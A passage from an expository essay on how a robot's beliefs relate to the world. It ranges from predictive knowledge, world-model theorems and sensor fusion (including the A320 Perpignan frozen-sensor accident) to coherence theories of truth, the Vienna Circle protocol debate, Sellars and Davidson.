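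The difference became clear when other predictions relied on these. The agent also had to predict whether it would touch something if it first turned left or right, and it learned this from the forward prediction. With the useless version, it predicted a wall on its right before it had turned to put the wall there, and it kept predicting a wall on its left while turning away from it. The standard measure was nearly the same for the good and bad versions.

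The Minecraft result is mainly a criticism of the measure. Kearney and colleagues note that it doesn't imply accuracy, because it only estimates how close a learner is to the best it can do with its inputs, and a learner with one constant input doesn't have far to go. Someone who defines truth as a match with the correct value can say that the useless prediction was simply false. The imagined signal is harder to dismiss, since there the worse prediction really was closer to the correct values overall. A robot with a million accurate predictions may have very few that bear on the cup. (It could also keep its errors low by staying away from the table.)

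A further difficulty for Sutton's original aim is that Kearney and colleagues could recognise the bad predictions because the room was simple enough for them to know where the walls were. This put them in the position of McCarthy's designer. However, they proposed a measure that the agent could compute alone, from the size of the weight it gives each input and how much it is still adjusting that weight. This measure separated the good predictions from the bad ones in the same room, which is encouraging, but one simple room is a weak test.

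### Truth as predicted experience

In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton went further than the Horde paper, which could be read as proposing only a convenient format for a robot's knowledge. He argued that because an agent gets information about the world only through its sensors and affects it only through its actions, everything we know about the world is a fact about our experience. Classical AI used sentences like On(BlockC, BlockA) and assumed that their truth values matched the world. Sutton would replace them with a summary of past experience that helps to predict and control future experience, without mentioning outside objects.

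He admitted that there is "quite a gap" between experience and knowledge such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", though he expected that research could bridge it. His conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, because information can be about something other than its immediate source. A doctor may learn about a broken bone only through an X-ray image, but she still learns about the bone.

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI safety, has defended a similar view about truth in general. He proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict what we experience. People often compare beliefs to a map and the world to a territory, and consider a belief true if the map matches the territory. Worley objects that this requires us to assume a territory before we have any standard for judging whether that assumption is true. In his version, the map consists of predictions and the territory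 consists of experience. He doesn't deny that there is an external world, but he thinks we should infer it from experience instead of assuming it, since every extra assumption is another way to be wrong.

One reader answered with the Game of Life, as McCarthy had. In this version, one inhabitant of the grid claims that a complete list of its cells exists and obeys four simple rules. Another replies that the claim is meaningless, because nobody inside the grid could ever write the list down. The first inhabitant is right. Worley responded that an inhabitant can at best infer the list and never be certain of it. This seems true, but the inference can be correct even if the inhabitant isn't certain of it.

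A different reader pointed out that a stopped clock gives an accurate prediction to anyone who happens to look at the right time. Worley could reply that the clock is wrong an hour later, so its record of predictions is poor. But if nobody looks an hour later, the reply works only if truth also depends on what people would experience. Something then has to determine what they would experience, and for a realist that is the territory. Another reader argued that a theory isn't simpler just because it leaves out why predictions succeed, and that correspondence needs only some territory or other, which one can keep revising.

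Worley accepts that his account makes truth subjective. Suppose one kitchen robot has a camera but no gripper, and the sugar jar always stands with its printed side towards the camera. "The cup is on the table" predicts everything this robot will ever see, so by Worley's standard it would be true for the robot and false for the engineer. These verdicts are consistent, but if the robot stored the sentence and the engineer denied it, they would no longer be disagreeing about the same thing.

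### Chisholm's argument

Philosophers had already discussed whether a statement about a physical object could amount to a set of predictions about sensations. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis held that such a statement implies judgments of the form "if I seem to see this and seem to do that, then in all probability I will feel such and such". Roderick Chisholm replied in 1948 that it implies nothing of the kind. Adapted to the kitchen, his argument goes like this:

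1. If P entails T, then P together with any further statement Q also entails T. In deductive logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion.
2. Let P be "the cup is on the table" and let T be "if the camera shows a cup and the robot sends its arm the command to grasp, then the contact sensor will read 1".
3. Let Q be "the wire to the contact sensor has come loose". Q is consistent with P, since a loose wire doesn't move the cup.
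4. P and Q together do not entail T. The robot could send the command and get a reading of 0, with the cup exactly where the sentence places it.
5. Therefore, P does not entail T.

Chisholm argues that one can find a Q like the loose wire for any prediction of sensations that P is supposed to entail, because a sensation always depends on the condition of the observer and the surroundings as well as on the object. The engineer can repair the entailment by adding "and the sensor is working normally" to P. But this addition is itself a statement about a physical condition, and by the same argument it doesn't entail any prediction about readings on its own. She will always need some statements about physical things that she hasn't yet translated into readings.

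Lewis answered that he had only claimed that the sensation would follow "in all probability", and that a probability can change when one learns something new. The cup's presence can make contact likely even though the cup and a loose wire together make it unlikely. This is a reasonable description of evidence but a less successful account of meaning. The probability of contact depends on everything else the robot knows about its arm, the light and the wiring, but the meaning of On(cup, table) doesn't seem to change whenever someone replaces a cable.

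Chisholm's argument is a stronger objection to Worley's view than to Horde, because Sutton and colleagues don't have to translate the sentence about the cup. Their demon predicts the contact signal, and if a wire is loose, the correct prediction is 0 wherever the cup is. Similarly, in the experiment with the floors, the correct stopping time depended on a physical condition that the demon didn't represent. The predictions have definite correct values in all these cases, but the demon's 0.81 can be wrong while On(cup, table) is true, and a jar in the right place can make it correct while On(cup, table) is false.

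### Whether success requires a true model

Even so, succeeding at enough tasks might require a robot to have an accurate model of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. The term "world model" has several meanings, from video generators to learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean the approximate probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

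Their theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from every state to every other. (A kitchen where cups can break for good doesn't qualify.) The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in order, such as "reach this state, then that one", including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. It has to achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, so δ = 0 means that it is perfect. Let P be the real probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out an estimate P̂ with an error of at most:

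|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is still at most 0.1.

The proof works by offering the agent choices that depend on P. Suppose a robot's grip on a wet cup holds with probability 0.7. The robot must choose, by its first action, whether to aim for at most k successes in its next 20 attempts or for more than k. For k = 13, the chance of at most 13 successes is about 39%, so a perfect robot chooses "more than 13". For k = 14, the chance of at most 14 successes is about 58%, so it chooses "at most 14". The switch at 14 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.7, even if the robot contains no number labelled "probability that the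 grip holds".

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But an agent can do very well without knowing about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the theorem's error bound for a perfect agent at 51 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. And an agent that only has to bring about the right state on the very next step can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

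For a robot with sensors, the theorem's most important assumption is that the agent observes its environment fully, receiving the state itself at every step. In the kitchen, the robot would be told where the cup is, so it could never mistake a sugar jar for a cup. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how the robot gets from sensor readings to the state of the world, which the look-up and the predictions were supposed to explain. Richens and colleagues write that it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it saw only part of its environment, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

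Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and don't see the full state. The extended theorem holds even if every state gives the agent the same observation, as in a completely dark kitchen. But the goals still refer to the real states, and the agent only has to make choices that are good for those goals, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be perfect without knowing the underlying world, and leaves open how much one could recover from such an agent. A kitchen robot that has to verify its own success is in this second situation, because it can only check goals that it can observe.

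MuZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2019, shows how well a program can perform without its internal states matching the world. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. One part turns the board or the screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third predicts which moves are promising and how well the game will go. MuZero plans by chaining these predictions.

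MuZero is trained to predict rewards, moves and outcomes. Its hidden states don't have to resemble the position on the board or contain enough information to redraw the screen. It can even search past the end of a game, through hidden states that don't correspond to any position. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which requires success at many goals, because MuZero has a single goal in each game. The theorem is also about what an observer can work out from an agent's choices, not whether the agent's internal states match those of the environment.

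A kitchen robot built like MuZero, with a reward for keeping the pad between 250 and 600 grams, would not need to distinguish a cup from a sugar jar. The two lead to the same rewards, so they could share a hidden state. If the robot also got a reward for serving tea, it would have to separate them, because it can't pour tea into a jar with its lid on. But cup-22 and cup-23 could still share a hidden state until somebody asked for a specific one.

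## Agreement between sensors as a sign of truth

A robot can also check one sensor against another, without waiting to see whether a prediction comes true. When the camera and the weight pad both indicate a cup, their agreement is evidence for On(cup, table) only if it is more likely to occur when the cup is on the table than when it isn't. The strength of the evidence depends on how often each sensor is wrong and whether the sensors tend to be wrong at the same time.

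### Three sensors and a vote

Suppose the engineer installs a second camera, so that three sensors each answer "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the cup is on the table. Each is wrong 1% of the time. Their errors are independent, which means that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The robot goes with the majority, which is wrong if exactly two sensors are wrong or if all three are:

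3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

This is about 0.03%, far better than the 1% for a single sensor. Now add a 0.5% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that makes all three sensors wrong together. (The sugar jar would be one if it had a cup printed on both sides.) The chance of a wrong majority becomes:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0053

The vote now fails about 0.53% of the time, almost 18 times as often as with independent errors alone. Adding more sensors would hardly help. With five sensors, independent errors would produce a wrong majority only about 0.001% of the time, but the common cause would keep the total failure rate at 0.5%.

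The common cause also limits how strong the evidence from a unanimous vote can be. With independent errors, three "yes" answers are about 970,000 times as likely if the cup is on the table as if it isn't. With the common cause, they are only about 193 times as likely, and the ratio for a unanimous "yes" can't reach 200 however many sensors the engineer adds. A little disagreement can then be better evidence, because it rules out the event that would make every sensor wrong. With four sensors, three "yes" answers and one "no" are about 9,800 times as likely with the cup as without it, compared with 191 times for four "yes" answers.

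### Readings that are numbers

Many sensors return a number, and two working sensors seldom return exactly the same one. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Keith Marzullo developed a method for sensors that each report a range, which contains the true value as long as the sensor is working. Suppose three sensors measure how far the cup is from the edge of the table, and they report 8 to 12, 11 to 13 and 14 to 15 centimetres. No distance lies in all three ranges, so at least one sensor is faulty. The method goes through the ends of the ranges in order and counts how many ranges cover each stretch:

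| Distance in cm | Number of ranges that contain it |
|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | 1 |
| 11 to 12 | 2 |
| 12 to 13 | 1 |
| 13 to 14 | 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 |

If only one sensor is faulty, the true distance must lie within the ranges of the other two, so the cup is between 11 and 12 centimetres from the edge. The third sensor must be faulty, even though its reading was the most precise.

In general, if at most f of n sensors are faulty, the method finds every value that lies in at least n − f ranges and returns the smallest range that covers them all. It works as long as fewer than half of the sensors are faulty, so it can handle one faulty sensor out of three or two out of five. If two of the three sensors could be faulty, the robot would have to accept any distance that lies in at least one range, and the result would run from 8 to 15.

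A faulty sensor can still make the answer less precise. If the third sensor had reported 12.5 to 15, the stretch from 12.5 to 13 would also have been in two ranges, and the method would have returned 11 to 13. The answer is guaranteed to be no wider than some working sensor's range only if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, so tolerating one fault with this guarantee takes four sensors.

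The engineer has to supply f, the number of faults the robot allows for. If the first two sensors are both wrong and the cup is really at 14.5 centimetres, a robot that allows for one fault will still conclude that the cup is between 11 and 12.

A Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy readings, compares each reading with a prediction. Suppose it predicts that the pad will show 310 grams. The prediction has a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 3 grams, and the pad's noise has a standard deviation of 4 grams. For independent errors, the squares of the standard deviations add, so the gap between reading and prediction should have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 grams. A reading of 318 is 1.6 standard deviations away, which is unremarkable, and the filter moves its estimate by 9/25 of the gap, to about 312.9. A reading of 340 is six standard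 deviations away, so the filter flags and ignores it if the engineer has set the limit at three.

The flag means the reading and the prediction disagree, but either could be wrong. If somebody has just dropped a 30-gram spoon into the cup, 340 is correct and the filter has discarded a good reading. The filter can also miss a slow fault. Suppose the pad drifts upwards by 1 gram per reading while the filter keeps correcting its estimate by 9/25 of the gap between the reading and the prediction. The gap levels off at about 2.8 grams, well within the limit of 15, and after 100 readings the estimate is almost 100 grams too high. A frozen sensor is just as hard to notice while the true value stays the same.

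### The A320 near Perpignan

Sensors on an Airbus A320 froze in this way on 27 November 2008. *Information Sheet I*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. An A320 has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift. In normal operation, the flight computers use the measured angle to prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

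Three days earlier, workers at Perpignan had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering these sensors. According to the BEA's final report, as quoted by the pilot James Albright, water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze while the aircraft cruised at about 32,000 feet. Within two minutes, both had stopped moving, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8 (3.7 according to the Flight Safety Foundation). Both values were right for cruising flight, so at first the frozen sensors still matched the aircraft's actual angle as well as each other.

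Back near Perpignan, the crew decided to demonstrate the stall protection. The captain slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual called for 14,000, and waited for the computers to intervene. The real angle of attack was rising, but sensors 1 and 2 still showed about 4 degrees, so the protection never came on. At 99 knots a stall warning sounded. The captain then lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds later. All seven people on board died. The crew's decisions also contributed to the accident. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* quotes the BEA's conclusion that the crew did not take into account the speeds in their programme of checks, and so did not stop the demonstration before the stall.

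The third sensor was working. The BEA inferred this from the stall warning, which sounded at about the right angle and which the Flight Safety Foundation's account attributes to sensor 3. The other two sensors had frozen almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle, and the monitoring system did not warn the crew. According to the findings Albright quotes, the blockage of sensors 1 and 2 disabled the protection. Those findings don't mention the claim, made in some retellings, that the computers rejected sensor 3 because it disagreed with the other two.

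The rule in the retellings may come from a similar incident. A report by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015) describes how the computers of an A321, a longer version of the A320, handle the three values. They compare each value with the average of all three and reject a sensor whose value is too far from it. As long as they accept sensors 1 and 2, they use only those two in later calculations. If the accident aircraft followed the same rule, its protection would have ignored sensor 3 even without rejecting it.

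This rule can also exclude a correct sensor that disagrees with two frozen ones. Suppose the readings are 4.2, 3.8 and 16 degrees, and only the last is right. The average is 8 degrees. The frozen sensors differ from it by 3.8 and 4.2 degrees, but the working one differs by 8, so the rule excludes the working sensor first as its reading moves further from the other two.

In November 2014, an A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when sensors 1 and 2 froze at similar angles. As an aircraft flies faster, the computers lower the angle at which their stall protection starts, and eventually the frozen value exceeded this limit. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't about to happen. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected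 sensor 3, which was working correctly.

The crew stopped the descent by pulling back on the controls. A fault message then appeared for sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. After rechecking the three angles, the technicians suspected that sensors 1 and 2 were frozen. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which turned off the protection, and landed safely.

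More sensors of the same kind don't remove this risk. The European aviation safety agency (EASA, 2012) issued an emergency directive after all the angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A330 became blocked during a climb. It suspected that the plates they were mounted on had caused the blockage. The US Department of Transportation published a rule requiring new software or upgraded flight computers on the A320 family after several reports of multiple blocked sensors.

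The Perpignan crew had a chance to discover the problem from a different kind of evidence. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. According to Albright, the two results differed enough that a message to check the weight appeared, but nobody noticed it. Ice in the sensors could not have changed the fuel calculation, so this comparison could reveal a fault that made sensors 1 and 2 agree.

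### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem with witnesses instead of sensors. In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that if several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, we can be confident that it is true, because they would be unlikely to invent the same details. He used this to explain why we can rely on memories that support one another. His claim was more modest than the one members of the Vienna Circle had debated in the 1930s, that coherence could replace comparison with the world.

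A numerical example supports Lewis's point. A cup is equally likely to be in any of ten cupboards. Each witness names the right cupboard with probability 0.2 and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. If one witness names cupboard 4, the chance that the cup is there rises from 10% to 20%. If a second independently names it, the chance rises to 36%, then to 56% with a third and 74% with a fourth. If the other three had copied the first, the chance would have stayed at 20%.

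In 1985, the American philosopher Laurence BonJour used Lewis's witnesses to defend the view that our beliefs about the world are justified by how well they fit together. He had to make a stronger claim than Lewis, that agreement could make a story credible even if no single report had any credibility to begin with, as long as the witnesses were independent.

Suppose, however, that each witness knows nothing about the cup and picks one of the ten cupboards at random. Four of them are unlikely to all name cupboard 4, but this is equally unlikely wherever the cup is, so the chance that it is in cupboard 4 stays at 10%. BonJour, who later gave up the coherence theory, was right that such agreement calls for an explanation. But if the witnesses are independent and know nothing, the explanation is luck, and if they talked beforehand, their agreement may be no evidence about the cup.

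When two sets of reports differ in size, the more coherent set isn't always more likely to be true, even if each report has the little credibility it needs and other things are equal. Suppose the robot stores "the cup is on the table" and "the camera doesn't see a cup". Adding "a newspaper is covering the cup" makes the set much more coherent, but the three sentences can't be more likely to all be true than the first two, because whenever all three are true, the first two are as well.

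Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that the hope also fails for sets of the same size. In their model, independent and equally reliable witnesses each report that a different sentence is true. For three sentences, the probability that all are true after all three positive reports is:

P = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the probability, before any reports, that all three sentences are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. The number x is how often a witness says "yes" to a false sentence, divided by how often a witness says "yes" to a true one. The better the witnesses, the smaller x is.

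Now compare two sets of three sentences about the kitchen. Each set has a 10% chance of being entirely true before the sensors report. In set A, exactly two sentences are false in all the remaining cases (90%). In set B, there is a 20% chance that exactly one is false and a 70% chance that all three are. The sensors then say "yes" to every sentence:

| | Good sensors (x = 0.1) | Poor sensors (x = 0.5) |
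|---|---|---|
| Set A is entirely true | 92% | 31% |
| Set B is entirely true | 83% | 35% |

Set A is more likely to be true if the sensors are good, and set B if they are poor. A measure of coherence that depends only on how the sentences in each set fit together doesn't take the quality of the robot's sensors into account, so whichever set it ranks higher, the ranking is wrong for one kind of sensor. In 2005, Erik Olsson proved a related result, which holds even if the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility. These theorems are consistent with Lewis's example, because his witnesses' agreement does raise the probability of their story. But they show that the coherence of a story alone isn't enough to determine how likely it is to be true.

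### Reliability instead of consistency

In *A Reliability Theory of Truth*, Schlechta (2018) tried to save the coherence theory by replacing consistency with reliability. Russell had objected that a sentence and its negation can each be consistent with the same theory. Schlechta took this to show only that consistency was the wrong way to understand coherence. In his version, people, thermometers, phone lines and theories are all agents that send messages, and every agent and message has a reliability between −1 and 1.

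If two messages about the same thing agree, the reliability of both goes up, and if they disagree, it goes down. The change then passes back to the agents that sent them. Schlechta dampens this effect for agents with a long record, so that one bad message doesn't greatly lower the reliability of a good source. A message that passes through several agents is at most as reliable as the least reliable of them. In one of his examples, somebody phones a weather station in Siberia over two noisy lines. If both lines transmit the same temperature, each line becomes more credible, even though the caller can't see the thermometer.

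In another example, three people measure an object's length. A known crackpot with a good ruler says 120 centimetres, someone who used his thumb says 90, and someone with a bent old ruler says 101. Schlechta's best estimate is 101. He accepts that the object has a real length but considers it irrelevant because we can't know it. We can only pick out the statements above some chosen level of reliability, and these are true in a relative sense.

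Weighting sources by their record improves on checking consistency alone. The crackpot's statement is consistent in itself, but it gets less weight because he has repeatedly been wrong. The engineer does something similar when she stops trusting a camera that often mistakes jars for cups.

The theory does less well with the frozen sensors. Schlechta discusses an example he credits to the logician David Makinson, in which the values are 8, 9 and −1, and holds that 8 and 9 deserve more credibility than −1. By the same reasoning, readings of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees would make each other more credible and a correct reading of 16 less credible. Schlechta does record the path of each message, so that agents can't raise their own credibility by passing praise in a circle. But this record would show no circle between sensors 1 and 2, because they never sent each other a message.

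Schlechta could answer that the robot or aircraft should use all its sources, including the weight calculated from the fuel. Enough contradictions from other sources would eventually lower the reliability of the frozen sensors. This seems right, though it depends on having sources that the same failure doesn't affect. He also concedes that we can't know whether revising our theories brings us closer to reality or further away. At Perpignan, the real angle of attack mattered to the people on board, even though the computers had only sensor readings.

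### What the robot would need to know about its sensors

Agreement is good evidence against any fault that would have made the sensors differ, but not against a fault that affects them all alike. An engineer uses facts about the world to sort faults into these two groups. She knows, for example, that one jet of water can reach two sensors on the same aircraft, that a power cut would stop two cameras but not a spring balance, and that anyone who deliberately corrupts the readings will try to make them agree. But agreement between sensors was supposed to support this kind of knowledge.

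A robot could try to learn how reliable its sensors are from their readings alone. If three sensors make independent errors, each with probability e, any two of them agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). For e = 0.01, this is 98.02%. A robot that observes this rate of agreement can infer an error rate of 1%, even if nobody tells it where the cup was. It only has to assume that the sensors are right more often than wrong and that their errors are independent.

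Adding the 0.5% chance of a common-cause failure makes each sensor wrong about 1.5% of the time. But two sensors that fail together also agree, so their rate of agreement rises slightly, to 98.03%. A robot that still assumed independence would calculate an error rate of 0.995% and conclude that its sensors had improved slightly.

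## The objection that a belief cannot be compared with the world

Whether the kitchen robot tests a sentence against a prediction or against another sensor, it compares one item in its memory with another. Philosophers have long argued that people are in the same position, and that this is fatal to truth as correspondence. Their reasoning, known as the comparison argument, goes like this:

1. A belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact.
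2. To find out whether a belief corresponds to a fact, one must compare the belief with the fact.
3. A fact is available for comparison only through another belief about it.
4. So one only ever compares beliefs with other beliefs.
5. So, if truth is correspondence, nobody can find out which beliefs are true.

Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, finds versions of this objection from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus to the twentieth century. The most famous version comes from Immanuel Kant's lectures on logic, which Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche turned into a handbook in 1800. If truth is the agreement of my judgment with its object, I have to compare the two to know whether the judgment is true, but I can do this only by making another judgment about the object. The handbook likens this to a man in court who calls a witness nobody knows. The witness tries to make himself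 credible by insisting that the man who called him is honest. When the robot cites a camera score of 0.96 in support of On(cup, table), the score is like that witness, and the sugar jar shows that such a score can be misleading.

People have drawn different lessons from the argument. Sextus concluded that we can't tell true judgments from false ones. Hilary Putnam thought we should give up the correspondence theory of truth. George Berkeley, in the eighteenth century, rejected the assumption that objects exist independently of minds. He held that an object like a cup is just a collection of perceptions, which would let us compare our beliefs with it directly.

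Vanzo argues that the mature Kant was nearer to Berkeley. On this reading, Kant thought we can check a judgment against perceptual judgments we cannot help making, as long as these fit the general laws of experience, such as the law that every change has a cause. He thought we tell waking from dreaming in the same way. The robot could use such a test to reject a cup that seems to appear from nowhere, but the sugar jar would pass, because somebody put it there. Kant's answer also requires that objects in space and time depend in some way on the mind that experiences them, which an engineer has little reason to believe about a cup and her robot.

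The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler reply. Even if truth consists in correspondence, it doesn't follow that we must detect correspondence to find out what is true. Water is H₂O, but people knew the Nile contained water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and we can still identify the water in a glass by tasting it. The objection assumes that a definition of truth must serve as a test for it. It also assumes that to know the cup is on the table, a person must know that this belief is true, but the usual definitions of knowledge require only that the belief be true and justified.

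Coherence is no easier to check. A robot would have to work out whether its complex sentences can all be true together. With 100 atomic sentences, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false, and no known method always avoids a huge search.

### The dispute over protocol sentences

In the early 1930s the comparison argument divided the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to connect all knowledge with observation. Its members disagreed about protocol sentences, which record observations. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Protocol Sentences*, Rudolf Carnap held in 1931 that science rests on primitive protocol sentences, which describe only what an observer is directly given and so need no further justification.

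The sociologist Otto Neurath disagreed. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. He wanted every protocol to name its observer. In his example, Otto's protocol at 3:17 reports that at 3:16 he said to himself that he had perceived a table in the room at 3:15.

Neurath then imagined a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon's left hand records that he saw nothing in the room but a table, while his right hand records that at the same moment he saw nothing but a bird. Science can't use both reports, and it may have to discard one or both. Neurath thought any protocol could be discarded in this way. When a new sentence conflicts with the existing system, scientists can either reject the sentence or change the system. He also imagined a sorting machine that rings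 a bell whenever someone feeds it a protocol that contradicts the rest.

A robot's sensor log would suit Neurath well. Its entries could have the form "the pad's log at 8:00:02: at 8:00:01 the pad registered 310 grams". If the pad later turned out to be faulty, the robot could find and discard everything the pad had recorded. Neurath would not privilege the robot's own log over another robot's. He held that Robinson Crusoe's notes from yesterday are related to Crusoe today just as they are to Friday. Neurath imagined a machine that rings a bell when sentences contradict each other, but somebody would still have to decide which ones to discard.

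Carnap replied in the same year with *Über Protokollsätze*, which appeared in English as Carnap (1987), *On Protocol Sentences*. He imagined finding a machine that displays numbered discs. Discs 1 and 4 appear together only when it is raining lightly, 1 and 5 when it is raining hard, and 2 and 4 when it is snowing lightly. An observer can work out a dictionary for the single discs, which then gives a translation for every pair:

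| | with disc 4 | with disc 5 |
|---|---|---|
| disc 1 | light rain | heavy rain |
| disc 2 | light snow | heavy snow |
| disc 3 | light hail | heavy hail |

The dictionary even translates the combination 3 and 5, which nobody has seen yet, as "it is hailing hard". The dictionary is a small grounding relation that an outside observer wrote by comparing the discs with the weather.

Carnap distinguished two ways to translate a signal. The robot's reading of 310 grams could be translated as "an object weighing 310 grams is on the pad", or only as "the pad is in the state that such an object normally produces". The statement about the pad is safer, but the one about the object is usually more useful. Moving from the first to the second means inferring a probable cause from its effect. Carnap also pointed out that only the translations of signals can contradict each other, because the signals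 themselves are events. So after the mistake with the sugar jar, the engineer could leave the logged readings as they are and rewrite the rule that turned them into "yes".

Alternatively, the observer could paint "it is raining" on disc 1. The machine's protocols would then belong to the language of science, and scientists could reject them like any other sentence. Carnap considered both arrangements legitimate and the choice between them practical. For a robot, there is a good practical reason to keep the raw readings. If its log contained only On(cup, table), nobody could apply a better rule to the old data.

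By then Carnap favoured Karl Popper's proposal that testing has no fixed end point. For example, by the law of the pendulum, a pendulum 245.3 centimetres long should take 3.14 seconds to swing back and forth. An experimenter times 20 swings at 63 seconds, or 3.15 seconds each, which is close enough. But someone could ask whether the clock was accurate, or have a physiologist confirm that the experimenter didn't have a fever. Each check produces more sentences that people could also check, and they stop when they decide to.

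Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, thought Neurath and Carnap had given up too much. In *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), he agreed that recorded protocols are only hypotheses. An observer may lie, a printer may make a mistake, and we only assume that the symbols in a book don't change by themselves. Symbols in computer memory occasionally do. But if truth were just agreement among sentences, a consistent fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook, and somebody who preferred the fairy tale could remove any conflict by rejecting the observations. Schlick argued that the origin of a sentence matters, and that true sentences must agree with those that come from observation. He saw no reason not to call this "agreement with reality".

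Schlick sought a foundation in *Konstatierungen*, or affirmations, which are momentary recognitions of what one is observing. But *Hidden Agendas* explains that an affirmation becomes a hypothesis as soon as it has led someone to accept or reject a claim. Schlick would therefore have regarded every entry in the robot's log as a hypothesis. The pad's signal at the moment it arrives would be closest to an affirmation, but a voltage isn't a recognition of anything.

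Carl Hempel summarised the dispute in his 1935 essay "On the Logical Positivists' Theory of Truth", reprinted in his *Selected Philosophical Essays*. In the passage quoted in *How To Develop a Theory of Truth*, he says that Neurath was the first to doubt the view of truth the Circle had taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and that Carnap made Neurath's ideas more precise. Hempel accepted that logic alone can't distinguish the protocols of science from those of a fairy tale. He said the difference is that scientists in our culture actually adopt the protocols of science.

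Hempel could say that a sensor log counts as evidence because the people who run the robots accept it. This is true as a description, but it doesn't explain why they should prefer a working sensor to a frozen one. Schlick could explain this better by pointing to how each sensor produces its readings. He also protested that he had often compared a guidebook's sentence about a cathedral with the cathedral itself, by looking at it. Hempel answered that Schlick had really compared the sentence with another sentence, which reported what he saw.

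### Whether a reading can be a reason

Two American philosophers later gave the third premise more support. In lectures in 1956, Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the myth of the given. Anything simply given in experience would have to support other knowledge without depending on any itself, and he argued that nothing can do both. A bare sensation doesn't depend on other knowledge, but it isn't a claim, so it can't be a reason to believe anything. The report "this tie is green" can be a reason, but only if the speaker already knows a good deal, such as which kind of light shows colours as they really are.

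In Sellars's story, a shop assistant named John sells ties under new electric lights. He calls a tie green, but when a friend takes it into daylight, it is blue. John learns to say that the tie only *looks* green in the shop. To say this, he had to know what being green is and when things look different from how they are, though people often treat "it looks green" as the safe starting point from which we infer "it is green". Similarly, the robot can't use the number 310 to learn anything about cups without a rule, and the engineer needed to know about cups and weight pads to write one.

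Donald Davidson argued in 1983 that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. A sensation can cause someone to believe that a cup is there, but describing that cause doesn't justify the belief. He still rejected scepticism, arguing that most of a person's beliefs must be true because an interpreter can only work out what they are about from the things that normally cause them.

Davidson's claim faces at least two objections. John McDowell argued that perceptual experience presents things as being a certain way, so it can be a reason for a belief without being a belief itself. Reliabilists like Alvin Goldman hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't give a reason. A rule that is right 99% of the time could then justify the robot's entry even if the robot stores no sentence about its own reliability. Sellars would object that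 reliability isn't enough for knowledge, since a thermometer is reliable but doesn't know the temperature.

The reliabilist answer seems adequate for a robot that only has to fetch cups, but less adequate for one that has to explain its conclusions. In either case, Sellars and Davidson were writing about justification, and a belief can match the facts even if nobody has a good reason to hold it, as a lucky guess does.

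### A cause instead of a comparison

A belief can also closely follow a fact without anyone comparing the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues this in *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012). He first states the objection in terms of maps, saying that you judge whether another person's belief is true by comparing your map of their map with your own map of the territory. He replies that your beliefs determine what you predict, but only reality determines what happens. For example, someone who is sure they can fly may step off a cliff, but they will still fall.

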